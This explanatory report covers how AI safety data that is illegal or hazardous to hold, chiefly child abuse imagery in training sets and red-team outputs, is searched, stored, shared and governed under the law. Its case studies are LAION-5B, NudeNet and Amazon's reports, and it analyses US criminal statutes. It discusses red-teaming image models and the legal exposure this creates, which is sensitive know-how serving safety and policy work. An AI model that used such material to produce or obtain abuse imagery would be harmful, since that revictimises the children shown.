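# How to store, share and audit AI safety data that is illegal or dangerous to hold

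## What safety data is illegal or dangerous to hold, and why does anyone need it?

AI safety data is the material that developers, auditors and researchers use to find out whether an artificial intelligence system can do harm, and to build safeguards against it. Most of it is harmless to own, but a small part is illegal or dangerous, such as photographs of child abuse that a web crawler collected into a training set, bomb instructions that a chatbot wrote during a test, or an expert's answer key to questions about dangerous viruses. Keeping such material can be a crime, or can make a weapon available to someone who would use it. People who test AI systems still need some of it, or a close substitute, because testing a filter only on harmless pictures gives little assurance that it will detect harmful ones.

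The strictest law applies to child sexual abuse material (CSAM), meaning images or video showing the sexual abuse or exploitation of a child. AI-generated CSAM is CSAM made or altered with an AI model, whether or not it shows a real child. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects reports of child exploitation in the United States, received more than 440,000 reports of AI-generated material in the first half of 2025, against 7,000 in 2023–2024, according to *Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Carnegie Mellon University and the child-safety organisation Thorn. Companies must also report illegal material that surfaces in model training or in their own tests, according to *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026), a guide from the Tech Coalition, the technology industry's child-protection body.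 Part of the rise may therefore come from companies looking harder rather than from more offences.

### The forms the material takes

Restricted material appears in AI work as training data under audit, test prompts, reference answers, model outputs, and examples used to train filters. The same text or image can move from one form to another, and its legal status can change when it does.

Image and language models learn from very large collections of files that programs copy from the web, mostly without anyone looking at them. An auditor who suspects that a collection contains child sexual abuse material (CSAM) has to handle the files to search it. Even a filtered collection may need searching. NIST, the US government's standards institute, noted in a 2024 report on synthetic content that the developers of LAION-5B, a widely used set of image and text pairs, had tried to remove sexually explicit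 and harmful content, but that some CSAM remained.

Test prompts are the requests that testers send to a model during red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system produce harmful output in order to test it. In the simplest version NIST describes, a developer gathers prompts already known from attempts to generate abuse imagery and observes how the system responds. Keeping a written list of such prompts may be lawful, but Kale and colleagues state that directly prompting a model for AI-generated CSAM is illegal in the United States. Invented prompts may not resemble what offenders actually type, according to *Child Safety Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety*, a web summary by Kale, Portnoff and colleagues of their paper.

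Reference answers matter most in tests of dangerous knowledge in fields such as biology or chemistry. A grader compares the model's reply with the correct answer. Without that answer, only a specialist could tell a confident but useless protocol from one that works. The questions reveal what the testers worry about, but the answer key is more hazardous because it may give an attacker information they lack.

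A successful red-team exercise leaves harmful output on the tester's machine, such as harmful instructions from a text model or new CSAM from an image model. The Tech Coalition warns that lawful tests can unexpectedly produce illegal content, and advises companies to set up reporting routes beforehand. It has also written a standard template for telling NCMEC that an image came from a test and has no typical suspect or victim, so that the police can separate these reports from others.

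Filters need examples too. A safety filter, or classifier, is a model that sorts content into allowed and forbidden, and it usually learns from labelled specimens of both. NIST suggests training such filters on known, vetted CSAM where the law permits, then measuring their precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged images that really are abusive. Recall is the share of abusive images that the filter catches:

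recall = images caught ÷ (images caught + images missed)

Nobody can measure a filter's recall, the share of abuse images it catches, without a test set in which someone has already confirmed which images show abuse. If a training set contained 10,000 abuse images, a filter with 99% recall would leave 100 of them in place. Kale and colleagues write that the law may in certain cases let developers extract embeddings (lists of numbers that a model computes from an image) from child sexual abuse material detected on their own platforms, and train a detector on those instead of the images.

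It is unclear how far the law on a dataset extends to derived artefacts, which are things made from the data, such as a trained model, a classifier or a filtered copy. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and MIT, examines this question. Official guidance in Britain and the United States treats data that can be converted into an image as equivalent to the image. A zip file qualifies because it maps one-to-one onto the image inside. A model's weights, the numbers it has learned, do not store images this way, though a model sometimes memorises one. In one experiment the paper cites, researchers tried 350,000 of the most duplicated training images and recovered only 109 near copies. Recovery therefore looks uncommon, but it is an open question whether an occasional recoverable image would make a model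 illegal material.

### Three legal positions, three remedies

| Legal position | Example | What a tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| A crime to possess, almost regardless of purpose | CSAM | An exemption in law |
| Lawful only with a reason or a clearance | A terrorist manual | Permission, or a reason that a court would accept |
| Lawful but hazardous | Data on what makes a virus spread | A judgement about risk |

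In England and Wales, creating, possessing and distributing CSAM are all offences, and the law covers both photorealistic AI images and cartoons. A good motive does not ordinarily make these acts lawful, because an abuse image injures the child in it whenever someone copies or views it. Mai and colleagues add that generating a new image is itself a revictimisation, so a test can cause the harm it is meant to prevent. AISI's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, which predates the latest change in British law, reports that, as a result, neither developers nor child-protection organisations could test models directly, and most companies fell back on "indirect and imperfect methods".

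A few bodies hold the material lawfully. Kale and colleagues describe what different organisations may do with it, mainly from an American perspective. Reporting hotlines such as NCMEC may store CSAM and train detectors on it, but may not generate it. Police are allowed to do all three, but may lack the money or technical skill. AI developers may use only hashes of known images, with narrow exceptions. A custodian is a body that holds restricted material and is responsible for its storage and use. For CSAM, the hotlines and the police are the obvious custodians.

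Anyone else needs the law to change. One model is a safe harbour, a rule that protects people from prosecution or lawsuits if they act in good faith and meet set conditions. Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* recounts that American computer-security researchers obtained something like it in 2022, when a new policy excluded good-faith research from charges under the main federal hacking statute. A statute gives firmer protection, because a government can withdraw a policy at any time. Britain's Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets the government authorise organisations to test whether a system can produce CSAM, but in November 2026 Mai and colleagues described this defence as not yet operational. Without such a rule, the legal risk can extend beyond the person who types the prompt. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial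 Intelligence Providers* (2026) concludes that under German law, a user's generation of CSAM may also have criminal consequences for the independent developers, researchers and company representatives responsible for the model.

Terrorist manuals and classified nuclear information call for less drastic treatment, because the law already allows some people to hold them. In some countries a person may possess a terrorist manual with a reasonable excuse, such as journalism or academic research. Classified nuclear information is open to people who hold a government clearance and need it for their work. Testers in either field therefore don't need a new law, but they do need to be recognised as legitimate holders under the existing one. The timing of that recognition matters to a cautious university, because an official grants a clearance before the work starts, whereas a court may consider an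 excuse only after an arrest.

Pathogen data, expert-written questions about weapons and collections of harmful prompts are often lawful to own and even to publish. The danger they pose is an information hazard, which Bostrom (2011) defines in *Information Hazards* as a risk arising from the spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. One subtype, the data hazard, lies in specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or a blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon. Another, the attention hazard, arises when someone draws notice to a potent idea, even one already in print, and so shortens an adversary's search among possible ways of doing harm. A collection of harmful prompts poses an attention hazard because, even if every prompt in it is already public, a sorted list of those that worked is more useful to an attacker than the scattered originals.

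The owner of such a list may not need a licence to publish it online. The owner, a funder or a journal therefore has to judge whether to release it to everyone, to some people or to nobody. Proposals to grade biological data by biosecurity level follow the same reasoning. Bostrom's definition does not settle that judgement, because he expressly leaves aside how large the harms are and how they compare with the benefits of the information. He also warns that clumsy suppression can backfire by signalling that a secret is valuable.

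A single experiment can also involve more than one of these categories. A red team may start with a list of prompts that is lawful to hold but may be risky to share, and running them may leave the team with an illegal image.

### Working without seeing or holding the material

Several techniques reduce how many people need to handle restricted data. The oldest is hashing, in which a program computes a short code, called a hash, from a file. Custodians share lists of hashes of known abuse images so that others can recognise those images without looking at them. *Separating fact from fiction* (Sexton, 2026), by the chief technology officer of the Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline, describes the procedure as checking whether a number (the hash) is in the database.

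An ordinary cryptographic hash changes completely if one pixel changes, so it finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash stays nearly the same when someone compresses, brightens or slightly alters a picture, and software can treat two sufficiently close hashes as a match. This method misses some altered copies and wrongly matches some unrelated pictures. According to *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), from the UK communications regulator Ofcom, a perceptual hash compares pictures, not their subjects. Two very different photographs of the same object would not match. NIST notes that an AI model can reconstruct the image from some perceptual hashes, so a list of hashes needs protection too.

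Neither kind of hash helps with an image that no hotline has seen, including any image a model has just generated. For these, a tester needs either a classifier, which again requires examples, or a proxy test. A proxy test uses lawful or harmless material, such as adult nudity in place of CSAM, to estimate how a system would handle forbidden material. Mai and colleagues doubt that the results always apply to the real material, since a model may represent it differently from the substitute.

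When outsiders need the data, a custodian can offer controlled access, which means releasing it only to approved people, for stated purposes and under conditions. Before approving someone, the custodian vets them by checking their identity, institution and purpose. Medical research has shared genetic records this way for years. The US National Institutes of Health's *Controlled-Access Data Repository Guidebook* (2025) requires reviewers to examine each request before anyone receives data. The applicant must be a permanent employee at about the level of a professor or senior researcher, not a student or postdoctoral trainee, so that someone senior is accountable for the whole team.

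Remote execution goes further by keeping the data with its custodian. Researchers send in code and receive only the results. OpenSAFELY, a platform run from the University of Oxford, does this with patient records held by family doctors in England. Researchers write their analysis using dummy data, the platform runs it on the real records, and they get back only summary tables and graphs. EleutherAI, an AI research group, and OpenMined, which makes remote execution software, used this approach to let third parties examine a language model's unpublished training set.

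For CSAM, the method is limited to what the custodian may legally do itself. A hotline could run an outsider's detector over its archive, but it could not run an outsider's image generator to see what it produces, because under the rules Kale and colleagues describe, the hotline may not generate the material either.

### Evidence that is itself the hazard

A safety claim needs evidence that others can check. To make tests reproducible, NIST advises sharing comprehensive datasets, human scores, experimental set-ups, tools and code. Following this advice in full for a test of weapons knowledge or abuse imagery would mean publishing dangerous weapons information or the abuse images themselves.

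Withholding everything doesn't work either, because results mean very little without details of the test. The Tech Coalition gives the example of 500 harmful outputs, which is a failure rate of 50% in 1,000 attempts but 0.005% in 10 million. A company can at least publish the number of attempts and describe its method. But if the material is CSAM, it cannot let a sceptic rerun the test, and Kale and colleagues note that no standard evaluation dataset exists because access to one would be illegal.

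Lawful data can be lost too. *Evaluation without Generation* (2026) presents a way to tell, without generating any images, whether someone has specialised an image model for harmful content, particularly CSAM. The researchers collected adult sexual images, removed any that detection software flagged as possible CSAM, and said that on publication they would delete the image sets and the model add-ons specialised on adult content. The deletion is easy to defend, but it means later researchers cannot recheck the published result on the original data.

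*Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes a partial solution, which is to run a test inside sealed hardware that issues a cryptographic certificate. The public can then verify which code ran on which model and dataset without seeing the protected contents. The prototype returned the expected results at 2.2 times the cost of ordinary processing on CPUs and 21.7 times the cost on GPUs, the chips that normally run large models. The certificate proves that the test ran as stated, but the public must still trust whoever wrote the hidden questions to have written good ones. Sealed hardware also doesn't make it legal to hold illegal data. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes a 2024 pilot between AISI and the AI company Anthropic. The pilot used GPT-2, an old public model, and part of a public biology dataset, so nothing in it was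 secret or forbidden.

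## How were abuse images found in LAION-5B, and what did the takedown achieve?

LAION-5B is a list of more than five billion links to images on the public web, each paired with a caption. LAION, a German non-profit, compiled it in 2022 from Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. Developers used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion, a popular family of image generators. In December 2023 David Thiel, chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, reported that hundreds of the links led to known CSAM. LAION withdrew the dataset the day before his report was published and released a cleaned version eight months later.

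Each entry in LAION-5B contained a link to an image, a caption, the image's dimensions and a few computed scores, including an estimate of how likely the image was to be "not safe for work". The dataset did not include the images themselves, so anyone who wanted to train a model had to run a program that visited the links and saved what it found. Every downloader therefore had a separate copy that LAION could not delete. The copies also differed because links stop working over time, so someone who downloaded in 2022 would have received pictures that were gone a year later.

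The law is much clearer about saved images than about the list of links. Thiel said in 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023) that anyone who had downloaded the full dataset certainly had CSAM, unless they had taken extraordinary measures to prevent it. It was unclear whether a link to an abuse image is itself illegal, or who is responsible when a scraping program collects illegal images.

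### How Thiel searched without looking

The Stanford team could not legally view CSAM, even to check a suspicion, so Thiel sent links and hashes to organisations that could examine the material or already held a database of it. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) combined several kinds of matching. Thiel explained the order of work in an interview with Hendrix, *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (2023).

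The investigation began with a tip from Alex Champandard, an AI researcher who had found an entry whose Spanish caption appeared to describe child exploitation. Thiel's team ran a sample of suspect links through PhotoDNA, Microsoft's perceptual hashing service, and got no matches. In September 2023 they started a more systematic search.

PhotoDNA accepted about five queries a second by default, so checking the whole dataset would have taken some 37 years. The team therefore started with the entries most likely to be abusive, judging by their captions and by the "not safe for work" score that LAION had already computed. This made the search feasible, but less likely to find an abuse image with a harmless caption and a low score.

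The team sent the link from each selected entry to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that fetched the picture, computed its hash and compared it with the hashes of known abuse images. The picture never passed through Stanford's computers. When PhotoDNA found a match, the team recorded the link and sent it to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), which runs Canada's reporting hotline and is legally allowed to view such images. Its analysts confirmed the match, rejected it, or noted that they could not tell the age of the person shown.

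The team then used the confirmed matches to search more widely. LAION's data included an embedding for each picture, and pictures with similar content have similar embeddings. The team looked up the nearest neighbours of every confirmed image and sent those to PhotoDNA as well. Removing false matches first was important because the neighbours of a wrongly flagged image would mostly be irrelevant too.

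MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* gives the figures for one segment of the dataset. PhotoDNA found 27 matches there, and a search of their neighbours produced 2,773 new candidates, of which 1,954 were still online. PhotoDNA matched 88 of these, but only 43 were distinct images because some appeared up to eight times. The neighbour search therefore led to more than three times as many matches as the first pass, although over 95% of the candidates still online did not match.

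To look for uncatalogued abuse images, the team ran unmatched pictures through a Thorn classifier in a temporary cloud environment and sent the highest-scoring links to C3P. Finally, NCMEC gave the team access to cryptographic hashes of known CSAM, which the team compared with the hashes already in LAION's metadata. This comparison finds only exact copies, but unlike PhotoDNA, it doesn't need a live link.

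According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, no researcher viewed abuse content. The team reported its matches to NCMEC and C3P to get the source images taken down.

### Three published counts

Press accounts of the study gave different but compatible totals. 404 Media reported 3,226 suspected instances, including 1,008 that outside reviewers had validated. Some of the other 2,218 may also have been abuse images. C3P confirmed matches only where it could, and an analyst cannot confirm a picture that has gone offline or one in which the person's age is unclear.

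The Verge Today's *AI image training dataset found to include child sexual abuse imagery* (2023) gives a third number, 1,679. It matches neither of the other totals, and how it was derived is unclear, so the safest figures are 1,008 for confirmed material and 3,226 for suspected material.

Thiel regarded both as significant undercounts. About 30% of the links his team checked were dead. If abuse images were as common behind dead links as behind live ones, the true total would be about 1.4 times what the team could see (1 ÷ 0.7). Thiel expected abuse images to disappear faster than ordinary ones, and told Hendrix his gut feeling was that the true total was two to five times the number found. This is an informed guess that nobody can now check by revisiting the links.

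### Warnings before the withdrawal

People at LAION had known of the risk for at least two years. In 2021 a researcher asked on the group's public chat server how it dealt with illegal content. Richard Vencu, LAION's lead engineer, replied that the group had tried to remove it but that there was "no guarantee all of them are out". In August 2022 someone reported a LAION-5B entry to Hugging Face, the platform that hosted the dataset, because its text related to paedophilia. An engineer who had worked on the dataset answered in March 2023 that the link was dead and that they had removed it anyway.

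LAION had filtered the data before release, using an image-recognition model to compare each picture with a list of unwanted terms. Thiel thought some of the terms were poorly chosen. "Underaged", for example, is a legal concept that such a model cannot reliably recognise, and people who post abuse images do not usually label them with it. He argued that if LAION had consulted a child-protection body, it could have filtered out every known abuse image while assembling the dataset.

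That is probably too strong, because Thiel himself blamed incomplete hash sets for part of his undercount. But it is hard to dispute the narrower criticism that LAION built a CSAM filter without involving the organisations that hold the reference data.

In its account of the clean-up, LAION (2024) objected that it learned of the study from a Bloomberg journalist one day before publication, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. Thiel confirmed to 404 Media that he had not contacted LAION. Security researchers normally warn a software maker privately first, so that it can fix a flaw before attackers hear of it. The complaint has some force, because LAION took the dataset down the day it heard, 19 December 2023, and a private warning might have stopped new downloads several weeks sooner.

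### Cleaning the list without publishing a map

Removing only the bad links from LAION-5B and uploading the rest would have created a new danger. Old copies were already in circulation, and anyone could have compared one with the new version to find the few thousand deleted links, which would have amounted to a directory of abuse images. Thiel told Hendrix that this problem had made him much less optimistic about cleaning the dataset, and at the time he thought it should be scrapped.

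To avoid revealing which links were illegal, LAION deleted a great deal of harmless material along with them. On 30 August 2024 it released Re-LAION-5B, which contains about 5.5 billion entries and comes in two versions. For the "research" version, LAION removed about 65 million entries that scored above 0.95 on its unsafe-content scale and also had suspicious words in the caption. For "research-safe", it lowered the threshold to 0.45 and removed 176 million entries, including most of the adult sexual content. The abuse links are a tiny fraction of either set of deletions, so holders of old copies can delete everything missing from the new list without learning which entries were illegal.

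LAION found the known abuse links by comparing hashes of the linked images with hash lists from C3P, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) and Thiel. It didn't have to open any links, because it had already computed the image hashes in early 2023 to stop attackers from swapping the picture behind a link.

| Supplier of the list | Hashes supplied | Matches in LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
| C3P | 14 million | 1,129 |
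| IWF | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Thiel | 3,114 | 1,714 |

The matches add up to 2,861, but LAION removed 2,236 links, so some links evidently appeared on more than one list. The 2,236 include the 1,008 links that Stanford had reported as validated.

LAION calls 2,236 a strict upper bound on the number of links leading to potential CSAM known to its partners. It reasons that many of the matched links must already be dead, because hotlines constantly work to get abuse images removed from the web. LAION would not open the links to check, since doing so could be illegal, but it roughly estimates that 1,228 of them were dead.

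This result bounds only the number of live links to images that the partners had already listed by July 2024. LAION wrote that it "clearly refutes" claims of many thousands of abuse links in the dataset, but LAION's own figures do not support that. C3P and the IWF together produced at most 1,147 of the matches, so at least 1,089 of the 2,236 links came from Thiel's list alone. Sixteen million hashes from two well-informed hotlines therefore missed nearly half of the links that LAION removed. Some of those extra links may not lead to abuse images, as Thiel's list was three times as long as the set that reviewers had validated. But a likely reason for the gap is that LAION compared exact hashes, which miss altered copies, whereas Thiel had found his candidates with perceptual hashes and similarity search.

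A hash list of either sort also misses any abuse photograph that no hotline has yet catalogued. LAION's broader deletion of high-scoring entries with suspicious captions probably removed some of these images, but not all. Thiel had supplied hashes for 92 detected images that scored below 0.95, and any uncatalogued image with a similarly low score would have stayed in the research version.

LAION also added a mild form of controlled access, requiring applicants for Re-LAION-5B to state their affiliation and agree to use the data for research. ABC News reported in *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* that Thiel commended LAION for significant improvements.

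### Copies and models that stayed in circulation

The withdrawal stopped new downloads from the official source, and the re-release gave researchers a lawful replacement free of known abuse images. Neither could remove the pictures that people had already saved. Hundreds of academic projects used the dataset and "perhaps hundreds" of commercial models were trained on it, according to an excerpt published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Stanford advised anyone holding a training set built from LAION-5B to delete it or have an intermediary clean it, and LAION gave similar advice. Each holder decided whether to comply, and LAION's announcement does not report how many did.

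Thiel told Hendrix that most of the harm lay in the trained models. He was most concerned about Stable Diffusion 1.5, an early version trained on a broad cross-section of the dataset, including sexual images of adults and ordinary pictures of children. Stability AI, the company most closely associated with Stable Diffusion, replied that another firm, Runway, had released version 1.5, and that Stability AI's own models used a filtered subset of the data.

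It is difficult to say how much the abuse images contributed to what the model could do. Thiel noted that a model that has learned about sexual activity and about children can combine the two without having seen an abuse image, and that a few thousand pictures among billions may not change its output drastically. Thiel still thought the images probably had some influence, especially where the same victim's image appeared many times, because repetition makes a model more likely to reproduce a picture. If a model can combine the two, deleting the illegal links would not by itself make a retrained model safe. The research-safe version of Re-LAION-5B does more to address this because it also removes most of the adult sexual material.

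Thiel called for platforms to stop distributing models based on version 1.5 that lacked safety measures. At the end of December 2023 he knew of nobody who had withdrawn one. By then there were probably thousands of derivatives, because hobbyists could continue training the model on their own pictures and share the result. Lloyd Richardson, C3P's director of technology, told O'Brien and Hadero, *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures* (2023), that the original was already on many people's own machines and could not be taken back.

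When LAION published the cleaned dataset, Thiel repeated that the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models". Runway had removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face the day before, on 29 August 2024. Runway described this as a planned retirement of research models it no longer maintained, and did not mention child safety. ABC News noted that David Evan Harris, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had recently asked the company why the model was still available.

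The model had already spread by the time Runway removed it, and the removal seems to have had little effect on offenders. A case study by Thorn, published by Partnership on AI (2024) that November, found that models based on version 1.5 were still the most popular way to produce AI-generated CSAM in dark-web communities devoted to child abuse. Some offenders had trained them further on real abuse images. The IWF's *AI CSAM Report 2026* (2026) records 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 the year before. This increase doesn't measure the takedown's effect, because video generators also improved greatly in that time.

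Rebecca Portnoff of Thorn suggested in 2023 that platforms go further by hashing misused models, as they already hash images, so that they could recognise and remove copies. She said that nobody was doing so at the time. By late 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission had also forced companies in five cases to delete models built on improperly obtained data. But such an order binds a particular company, so it would not remove copies of a model from thousands of private computers.

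### NudeNet, a detector's training set

Unlike LAION-5B, which was a list of links, NudeNet contained the image files themselves. It was a collection of more than 700,000 pictures for training software to detect nudity, and Academic Torrents, a file-sharing site for researchers, had offered it since June 2019. C3P examined the collection using image matching and manual review, and announced its findings in *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset used for developing AI moderation tools*. The AI Incident Database lists the case as *Incident 1349*, dated 24 October 2025.

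C3P found nearly 680 images that it knew or suspected to be child sexual abuse and exploitation material or other harmful material involving minors. More than 120 of them showed identified or known victims. The 680 images make up roughly one in a thousand pictures in the collection, compared with one validated image per 5.8 million entries in LAION-5B. The rates are not strictly comparable, because C3P could look at the pictures and counted a wider range of material. Still, a much higher rate is not surprising, because someone had assembled the collection from pornography sites and social media specifically to obtain nude images. C3P did not search for abuse images that it had not previously catalogued.

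NudeNet had also spread widely through academic research. C3P identified more than 250 academic works that cited NudeNet, used it, or used a classifier trained on it. It reviewed 50 of them and found that 13 had used the dataset and 29 the classifier. Researchers who used the dataset may have held illegal images for years without knowing it. Those who used the classifier didn't need the images, but the legal status of a classifier trained partly on CSAM is as unsettled as that of an image generator trained the same way.

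The images came to light by accident when Mark Russo, an app developer, uploaded the dataset to his Google Drive without knowing what was in it, and Google suspended his accounts for containing child abuse content. Russo reported the dataset to a child-safety organisation, which led to its removal, but he could not get back into his accounts for months, as 404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data* recounts. Google's scanning had correctly detected illegal files, but Google penalised someone who had downloaded a widely cited academic dataset in good faith. A researcher who heard of the case would have reason to delete a suspect dataset quietly rather than report it.

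C3P asked Academic Torrents to take down the NudeNet dataset, and the images it had identified are no longer available there. It also recommended that university ethics boards ask where a project's training data comes from and require reasonable steps to keep abuse images out. Such a check might have found the abuse images in NudeNet much earlier, at least at universities with access to a hotline's matching tools.

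### Amazon's million reports

Large developers now search their training data before using it. Google and OpenAI told Bloomberg they had found potential CSAM this way and reported it to NCMEC. Meta and Anthropic said they also scan, and Anthropic said it had not reported any such material from its training data. Amazon reported far more than the others. The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026), a reprint of the Bloomberg investigation, described hundreds of thousands of reports in 2025, all from automated hash matching.

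Three months later, Amazon (2026) stated in a letter to Senator Charles Grassley that it had reported 1,098,047 suspected items from public web data, and that staff had since reviewed them and found only 4,376 to be CSAM. The company retracted the other 1,093,671 reports. Its scan therefore had a precision of 0.4%, meaning that about one in every 250 flagged items was CSAM.

The cause was the matching threshold, the operator's choice of how close two hashes must be to count as a match. Amazon deliberately set a loose threshold to miss as little as possible. This works for cleaning a training set, since a developer with billions of pictures can discard a million harmless ones with little loss, but the false matches are a heavy burden for a hotline. NCMEC said it could not act on Amazon's reports because they did not include where the pictures came from. According to Pfefferkorn's *Letter to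 NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, the reports also left out the files and their hashes. Amazon has since changed its detection process and given NCMEC the links to confirmed images where it had them.

The reports also distorted public understanding of AI-generated CSAM. NCMEC's form had a single "Generative AI" box, which companies ticked both for AI-generated images and for old photographs found in training data. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher, calculated that Amazon made at least 78% of the AI-related reports in the first half of 2025, and none of Amazon's involved AI-generated material. Kale and colleagues cite more than 440,000 reports for those six months, but that figure is not a count of AI-generated images, and most of the apparent surge came from Amazon's scan of its training data.

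The corrected figures are still substantial. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) lists more than 12,000 reports in 2025 of CSAM in AI training data from sources other than Amazon. This is hard to reconcile with the "handful" that an NCMEC official had mentioned to Bloomberg two months earlier, and NCMEC does not explain the difference. Amazon's confirmed total is easier to interpret. The company found 4,376 abuse images among billions of items from the public web, the same order of magnitude as the 2,236 links LAION removed from a list of 5.8 billion. The methods differed, but both results suggest that a developer who collects several billion pictures from the open web will collect at least a few thousand abuse images that hotlines already know about.

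## When does United States law make safety testing a crime?

Testing an image model carries a legal risk that scanning training data for abuse images does not, because a test can create a new abuse image. United States federal law has no exemption for people who run such tests to make a model safer. Whether a test breaks the law depends mainly on what the resulting image shows and what the tester knew when asking for it.

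### Which images the statutes cover

The main offences are in section 2252A of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, which makes it a crime to knowingly receive, distribute or possess "child pornography", the term federal statutes still use for CSAM, or to knowingly access it with intent to view it. Possession carries up to 10 years in prison, or up to 20 if the child shown was under 12 or had not reached puberty. Receiving or distributing it carries at least 5 years and up to 20, even for a first offence. Attempts carry the same penalties.

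Section 2256, which contains the U.S. Code's *Definitions for chapter* 110, sets out what counts. The image must show sexually explicit conduct, which includes a "lascivious exhibition" of the genitals as well as sexual acts. It must also meet one of three conditions:

- A real person under 18 engaged in that conduct when someone made the image.
- The image is digital or computer-generated, and is indistinguishable from one of a real minor engaged in that conduct.
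- Someone created or altered the image so that an identifiable minor appears to be engaged in that conduct.

A picture is "indistinguishable" if an ordinary viewer would conclude that it shows an actual minor. This definition excludes drawings, cartoons, sculptures and paintings. A minor is "identifiable" if the face, likeness or another feature, such as a birthmark, is recognisable as that of an actual person. Prosecutors do not have to prove who the person is.

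An image model's output can meet any of these conditions. The model may reproduce a photograph from its training data, depict a realistic but fictional child, or combine a real child's face with a fictional body. A person looking at the output often cannot tell which has happened.

The difference matters because section 2252A provides a defence if nobody used an actual minor to produce the image. The defendant must raise this affirmative defence, support it with evidence and normally notify the court at least 14 days before trial. It does not cover images of an identifiable minor. Congress wrote the defence in 2003, and it is unclear how it applies to a model that learned from photographs of children. A prosecutor could argue that such a model always uses actual minors, while a defendant could reply that only the particular picture counts. Even on the defendant's reading, a tester would need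 to show that the picture was not a near copy of a real photograph, which is difficult without access to the training data.

Section 1466A, the U.S. Code's *Obscene visual representations of the sexual abuse of children* provision, applies to visual depictions of any kind, including cartoons, and the child does not have to exist. The depiction generally has to be obscene. Under the Supreme Court's 1973 test in *Miller v. California*, a work is obscene if the average person, applying community standards, would find that it appeals to prurient interest, if it presents sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and if it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. The statute also covers depictions of certain graphic acts that lack such value, even if they don't meet the rest of the obscenity test.

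Section 1466A matters to testers mainly because it covers production. Someone who knowingly produces an obscene picture of an invented child faces the same 5 to 20 years in prison as someone who distributes photographs of real abuse.

| What the picture shows | Main statute | Can the defendant rely on the absence of a real child? |
|---|---|---|
| A real child, for example in a memorised training photograph | 2252A | No |
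| An invented child who looks real | 2252A, and 1466A if the picture is obscene | Under 2252A only |
| An identifiable child in an altered or generated picture | 2252A, and 1466A if the picture is obscene | No |
| A cartoon of an invented child | 1466A, usually only if the picture is obscene | No |

Both statutes cover only visual depictions, so neither applies to a story written by a language model. Such text can still be unlawful, because the obscenity test also applies to written descriptions of sexual conduct.

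### Why a good purpose is not enough

Neither statute has a defence for research, journalism or safety testing. The word "knowingly" protects someone who does not know what a file contains, but not a tester who does, whatever their reason for having it.

The Supreme Court accepted a similarly broad law in *New York v. Ferber* (1982), according to *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), a recent appeals court opinion copied on Law.co. New York's highest court had struck down a state ban on sexual performances by children, partly because it could also apply to medical books and educational material. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that the Constitution does not protect CSAM, whether or not it is obscene. It called the value of such performances "exceedingly modest, if not *de minimis*".

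A tester charged under section 1466A could still argue that an image from a safety study has scientific value and is therefore not obscene. This argument seems weak, because the obscenity test concerns the value of the work, and a researcher's generated abuse image contains no more science than an offender's. The image's value is irrelevant under section 2252A.

A prosecutor may well decide not to charge a safety team that works openly and reports what it finds. But the team has no reliable way to get that decision before it starts, and the charges it risks carry a minimum sentence of five years in prison.

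### What a tester may do with one unexpected image

Suppose a tester is checking whether an image model refuses requests for adult nudity, and one output appears to show a child. The tester has probably not committed a crime yet, because the offences require knowledge and the tester did not expect the picture. Once the tester recognises what it shows, keeping the file can become knowing possession, and reopening it may count as accessing it with intent to view.

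Both statutes provide a narrow defence to a possession charge for someone who has fewer than three images. The person must promptly and in good faith either take reasonable steps to destroy every image or report the matter to a law enforcement agency and give it access to the images. The person may not keep any image or let anyone other than the agency see it. The neighbouring section 2252 punished possession only of three or more items until 1998, when Congress reduced the minimum to one.

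This defence suits a single accident much better than organised testing. An image generator may return several pictures for one prompt, and an automated test may run thousands of prompts before anybody looks at the results. If three of those pictures are illegal, the defence is unavailable however quickly the tester acts. It also does not apply to charges of production, receipt or distribution, so it cannot protect someone who deliberately asked for the image.

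The ban on letting anyone else see the image also prevents a tester from asking a manager or company lawyer to look at it, as a careful employee normally would. The tester can describe the image in words, but showing it to them would forfeit the defence, and sending it could be a separate offence of distribution. The same applies to a university ethics board, because the only exception is for law enforcement.

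The text of the defence leaves it unclear whether a report to the CyberTipline, NCMEC's reporting system, counts as a report to a law enforcement agency. NCMEC passes reports on to law enforcement, but federal law describes it as a private, non-profit organisation. An individual who wanted to rely on the exact wording would be safer reporting the image directly to the police or the FBI, or destroying it.

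#### When the tester works for a company

A company may have a duty to report the image under Section 2258A, which applies to "providers" (PolicyRisk's *Reporting Requirements of Providers*, as of April 2026). Counsel Stack's *Definitions* defines a provider as an electronic communication service provider or a remote computing service. The U.S. Code's *Definitions for chapter 121* defines a remote computing service as one that offers computer storage or processing to the public. A company that runs a public image generator plausibly qualifies. A university laboratory that only tests other people's models probably does not, so it would have neither the duty nor the legal protection that goes with it.

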